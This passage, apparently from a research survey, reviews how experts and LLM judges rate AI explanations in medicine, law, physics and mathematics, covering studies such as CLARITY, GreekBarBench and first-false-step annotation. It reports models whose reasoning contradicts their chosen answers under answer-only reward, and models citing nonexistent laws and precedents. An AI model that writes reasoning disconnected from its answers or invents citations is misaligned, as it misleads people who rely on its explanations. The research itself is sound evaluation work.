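Earlier research on formats relied on self-reports. *What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee et al., 2023) compared five formats, with healthcare workers judging the medical questions. Participants reported better understanding and more trust when a rationale quoted its source and reasoned in depth. But they gave these ratings only for correct answers, so the study couldn't show whether the same formats would also increase trust in wrong ones.

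Participants in the two newer experiments answered general questions at the end instead of rating each explanation, so neither experiment tested whether the explanations people rate highly are the ones that help or mislead them. Spitzer and colleagues report that radiologists' accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points between formats, but the radiologists found the advice about equally helpful in every format, so a survey alone would not have identified the best one.

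Xu and colleagues asked participants whether the explanations had helped them decide, and included the physicians' ratings as a control in their statistical models. Each extra point on the rating scale was associated with a 0.6-point larger gain in accuracy, which could easily be chance (−0.3 to 1.6). This figure combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so a rating that predicted good decisions in one situation and bad ones in the other might show no relationship overall.

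Experts' ratings were not a reliable guide to safety either. Three dermatologists scored the explanations in the skin study for how accurately they described the image and how well they supported the diagnosis. An explanation could score well on both and still support the wrong diagnosis. When the AI was wrong and the explanation scored highly, written explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by 12.0 points more than heatmaps did (1.0 to 23.1).

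## Explanations judged by lawyers, physicists and mathematicians

A legal answer consists mostly of reasons, whereas a diagnosis can be right even if the reasons for it are poor. An examiner or a client needs to know which rule applies and why the facts satisfy it. Studies therefore treat accurate use of legal knowledge as a separate criterion, though they give it different names.

### What "professionalism" means in CLARITY

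In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call this criterion professionalism. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions from Chinese judicial exams and, separately, on US medical licensing questions. When they rewarded the model only for choosing the right options, much as STaR's filter does, its accuracy on the legal questions rose from 29.3% to 58.5%. But its reasoning agreed with its final answer in only 69.3% of responses, down from 92.3%. In some of the inconsistent responses, the model rejected an option in its reasoning and then chose it.

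CLARITY is a training method that penalizes a model when its reasoning contradicts its final answer. A second small model identifies which options the reasoning supports and compares them with the final answer. With this penalty, 94.1% of the legal responses were consistent and 56.4% of the answers were right.

People who had passed the professional exam in law or medicine then scored 50 randomly chosen responses on three criteria, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Each cell below gives the average score for answer-only training, then for CLARITY.

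| Criterion | What the expert judged | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the reasoning and conclusion are logically sound and consistent | 3.0 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.8 |
| Professionalism | Whether the knowledge cited is accurate and contributes to the reasoning | 2.6 / 2.8 | 3.9 / 4.2 |
| Readability | Whether the text is clear, fluent and easy to follow | 2.9 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 3.5 |

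Professionalism here concerns facts, whereas in several medical rubrics it covers tone and presentation. Readability is the criterion for wording. Correctness concerns logic more than the truth of each legal or medical claim, which is also unusual.

One of the legal questions shows how a response could deserve a high score for correctness but a low one for professionalism. Two companies had agreed to settle disputes by arbitration, but one sued the other in court. The defendant raised no objection until it was about to lose, then produced the agreement, which the court found invalid. The sensible option is to continue the trial. Suppose a model wrote that a party can invoke an arbitration agreement at any time before judgment, but that this agreement is invalid, so the trial continues. The conclusion follows and the text is easy to read, but the rule is false, because Chinese law treats a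 party that doesn't object before the first hearing as having given up the agreement.

The gains in the table are small. If each average comes from 50 responses, a gain of 0.1 could mean that five responses scored one point higher. Lin and colleagues don't report how many experts there were or how much they agreed, so the differences could be due to chance or to one rater's habits.

On the automatic check, the consistency of the legal responses rose by almost 25 percentage points, yet the experts' score for correctness, which includes consistency, rose by only 0.1. One possible reason is that the model still answered more than 40% of the questions wrongly, and reasoning that is consistent with a wrong answer may still be unsound.

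### Citing a rule and applying it

Professionalism in this sense means finding the right rule and showing that the facts meet its conditions. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of Chinese legal tasks with expert rubrics, doesn't let rubric writers combine citing a provision, identifying its conditions and applying it to the facts in a single criterion. According to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), the earlier benchmark LegalBench had a law-trained person mark explanations for both correctness and analysis. A misstated rule or a wrong outcome counted against correctness. Analysis required drawing inferences from the facts, so an explanation that gave only the rule and the outcome could be correct but contain no analysis.

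Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025), in *GreekBarBench*, had two licensed Greek lawyers score answers to 87 bar exam questions, with five models answering each question. The lawyers gave every answer three scores from 1 to 10:

- **Facts:** whether the answer understands the facts of the case and uses the relevant ones.
- **Cited Articles:** whether it cites the right articles of law and interprets them correctly.
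- **Analysis:** whether it applies the articles to the facts and reaches a sound conclusion.

Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.74 across the three scores, which is high for ratings of free text. On the 2024 exam, where the pass mark was 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall average (7.55), followed by OpenAI's o1 (7.52). The models had the relevant chapters of the legal codes in their prompts, so they had to select the right articles but not remember them. An LLM judge produced the paper's separate averages for the three dimensions, and it gave most models their lowest scores for cited articles.

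One question asked who was liable when a dermatologist's assistant burned a patient's face with pure acetic acid from a bottle that should have held a diluted solution. Article 914 of the Greek Civil Code makes a person liable for damage they cause unlawfully and through their own fault, and Article 922 makes an employer liable for unlawful damage that an employee causes at work. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited both articles and concluded that the assistant and the dermatologist were liable. Its answer received 10 out of 10 on all three criteria.

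However, the answer applied Article 914 with little explanation, calling the assistant's act culpable without saying why. The reference answer includes the missing fact that she did not check the contents of the bottle before using it. An LLM judge flagged the omission and gave the answer 7 for facts. The lawyers may have considered her fault obvious, or they may have been generous to an answer with the right articles and the right result. Their written instructions were only to score each dimension, so they had to decide for themselves how much explanation an application needs.

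A Japanese study gives some evidence that the two skills can improve separately. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had seven members of a law faculty mark 189 answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. These models, which are now old, averaged 25.6 out of 100, and anyone who scores below 25 on the real exam fails.

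The experts gave each answer one overall score but could add comments, and did so for 104 answers. Some prompts contained sample answers to other questions, and some also contained the relevant statutes. Experts complained of missing or wrong statutes in 11 of 32 commented answers (34%) when the prompt contained only sample answers, and in 6 of 36 (17%) when it also contained the statutes. Complaints about weak application to the facts hardly changed, at 31% and 28%. The numbers are small, so the drop in complaints about statutes could be chance, and an expert who left no comment may still have noticed a fault. But the pattern makes sense, because a list of the right statutes doesn't show how they apply to a complicated set of facts.

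A law graduate also checked every law and precedent cited in the 189 answers. About 15% of the 2,575 mentions of laws were false, as were 67% of the 441 mentions of precedents. Answers with more false citations did not necessarily get lower marks. When the prompt contained only the question, 35% of o3's citations were false, compared with 12% of GPT-4o's, but o3 averaged 29.8 points and GPT-4o 16.2. GPT-4o made only about a seventh as many citations, so it had fewer chances to make false ones. The graduate also accepted any real law or precedent that the model described accurately, even if it had no bearing on the case. The number of false citations is therefore a poor measure of whether an answer cites the right rule.

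### How far lawyers agree

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, reduced the lawyer's task to a checklist. They used a language model to turn Korean court judgments into lists of the issues that the court had decided, arranged so that each main issue branches into smaller ones. Models read the facts and predicted the court's order. For each issue, two groups of licensed lawyers then marked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. The score out of 10 is

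score = 5 × (order correct) + 2 × (issues covered / all issues) + 3 × (issues covered and correctly decided / all issues)

where the first bracket is 1 for a correct order and 0 otherwise.

In one case, an insurer had to pay only if a death resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external. The model o3 addressed the right issues but decided one wrongly, concluding from a paramedic's report that the person had choked. Another model, EXAONE 3.5, did not break the main issue down into these conditions. The checklist distinguishes between these two failures. It would also give 5 points both to a response that predicted the correct order but raised no relevant issues and to one that decided every issue correctly but predicted the wrong order.

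The two groups of lawyers marked responses to 44 cases, and their alpha was 0.87. That figure appears to be for the total score. If so, the five points for the order probably raised it, since lawyers have little reason to disagree about whether a predicted order matches the real one. Even so, agreement is usually much lower when legal experts grade without such a list. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58 (intraclass correlation). In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people marked each answer with a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

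Some of this disagreement arises because a legal question can have more than one defensible answer. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. Lee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving out cases in which the judge had discretion over the final order. But only the court's view of each issue counts as correct on their checklist, so a response that argued well for a different view would lose points.

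Detailed criteria can also miss what experts value. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising attorneys judge legal documents such as client advice and draft arguments. The researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at three levels of quality. The attorneys scored some documents with expert rubrics and compared others in pairs. When the results were pooled for each task, the comparisons put the three levels in nearly the intended order (an average rank correlation of 0.908), while the rubric scores barely matched it (0.150). The gap was much smaller for single judgments. Attorneys favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when comparing and 54.2% when scoring, where chance is 50%.

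The better documents were also longer. In a follow-up test with the lengths reversed, about two-thirds of the attorneys' preference for the better documents was associated with length. Legal analysis may need the extra space, but the attorneys may also simply have liked longer texts, as other raters do. Choosing between two documents also doesn't show whether the rejected one cited the wrong rule or applied the right one badly.

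An LLM judge may overlook these faults. In a Polish exam for members of a procurement appeals board, the official committee failed three model-written judgments, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-4o had the same criteria and the correct legal analysis but gave them 85 to 90, according to Nagl. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that the two gave similar scores for style and differed most on the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument.

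### The first false step in a physics solution

Under German examination law, an examiner who has penalized a mistake may not also penalize later reasoning that is wrong only because of it. The examiner must therefore decide which later errors are new. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) avoided this decision in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* by recording only the first false step.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be hard for advanced models. The models wrote 237 solutions in numbered steps. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained an error in the reasoning.

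The first false step is the earliest step that makes a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. It counts even if the model later corrects it or the answer doesn't depend on it. A plausible claim without a full derivation is not an error. Neither is trying an approach and dropping it, unless the attempt includes a false claim.

In an example from the annotators' instructions, a problem states that an object falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. The correct label is step 2, the earlier mistake. Choosing step 7 would require annotators to judge which mistake mattered more, and the researchers expected them to agree less often about that.

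To test the scheme, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions in a pilot. The agreement figures are for pairs of annotators and are not corrected for chance.

| What annotators judged | Result | Used in the main study |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 agreement | Yes |
| Whether the reasoning contains an error | 0.859 agreement | Yes |
| Which step is the first false one | 0.434 agreement, or 0.643 within one step | Yes, with disputes settled afterwards |
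| Coherence | Same value in 92.2% of 103 judgments | No |
| Type of error | One of two categories in 74.5% of 98 judgments | No |

Agreement alone is a poor reason to keep a criterion, as the coherence ratings show. If two annotators each gave the most common value 92.2% of the time at random, they would still agree on about 85% of solutions. That is almost the same as the actual agreement on whether an error existed, but readers would learn almost nothing about the solutions from the coherence ratings. A useful criterion has to distinguish between texts, and raters have to largely agree on the distinctions. Coherence might still be worth rating for weaker models whose solutions are sometimes incoherent.

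Identifying the exact step with the error is much more informative than a yes or no, but annotators chose the same step less than half the time. Lower agreement is expected when there are many more possible answers, but chance doesn't explain the whole gap. In the main study, annotators answering at random would have matched about 15% of the time on the step and about half the time on whether there was an error. At those rates, chance-corrected agreement in the pilot would be roughly 0.3 for the step and 0.7 for the existence of an error. Neighbouring steps were often both defensible choices, and annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. A study that needs only the share of flawed solutions can therefore ask just whether there is an error, but one that needs the location has to set aside resources for settling disputes.

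Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models produced a second set of labels by debating all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which set each label came from, and he set the final label himself for 16 of the 24 solutions that had the right answer but contained an error. The labelers also had the reference answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that ended correctly. Of 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

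The figure of 24 also includes errors that did not matter to the answer. Eight were in explorations the model abandoned or claims it later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the result. Only two of the 154 solutions had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer itself. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but gave as its reason that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

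A teacher or an editor would want to know about all 24 errors, but someone checking whether the argument supports the answer would care mainly about the two. The label for the first false step doesn't distinguish those two from the rest. Unlike the doctor's marks for exam answers, it also doesn't record what kind of mistake the model made, so Yeadon and colleagues had to sort the errors afterwards.

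### When a proof checker has settled correctness

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Once a proof passes, a rater doesn't need to check whether the theorem is true. Machine-checked proofs matter more now that AI is solving a growing number of major open problems in mathematics, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026).

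The certificate covers the formal proof, but mathematicians usually read a version in ordinary language, which can misdescribe a step or leave out the idea that makes the argument work. An expert could mark false steps in that version even though the theorem is certainly true. If there are none, the expert can still judge how clear the proof is and how much insight it gives into why the theorem holds.

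Two correct proofs can differ in how well they explain a result. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof checks that the formula holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². Another arranges dots in a square and adds an L-shaped border, which always contains the next odd number of dots and makes the square one dot wider. A proof checker could accept a formal version of either. Many readers would find the square a better explanation, although a reader used to algebra might find the first proof equally clear.

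Mathematicians also value things that have little to do with how a proof is written. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) responds to a group of AI-proved results partly in his own field. He stresses how much the questions matter to him and calls one object in the results "simple, easy-to-describe". Both remarks concern the results more than the proofs, so a study that asked mathematicians only for an overall rating could mistake a theorem's importance for the clarity of its explanation.

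Rating importance, clarity and insight separately would reduce this problem. Researchers could also test insight without relying on opinion by asking readers of a proof to prove a related result, much as Joshi and colleagues gave people new questions after they had read a rationale.
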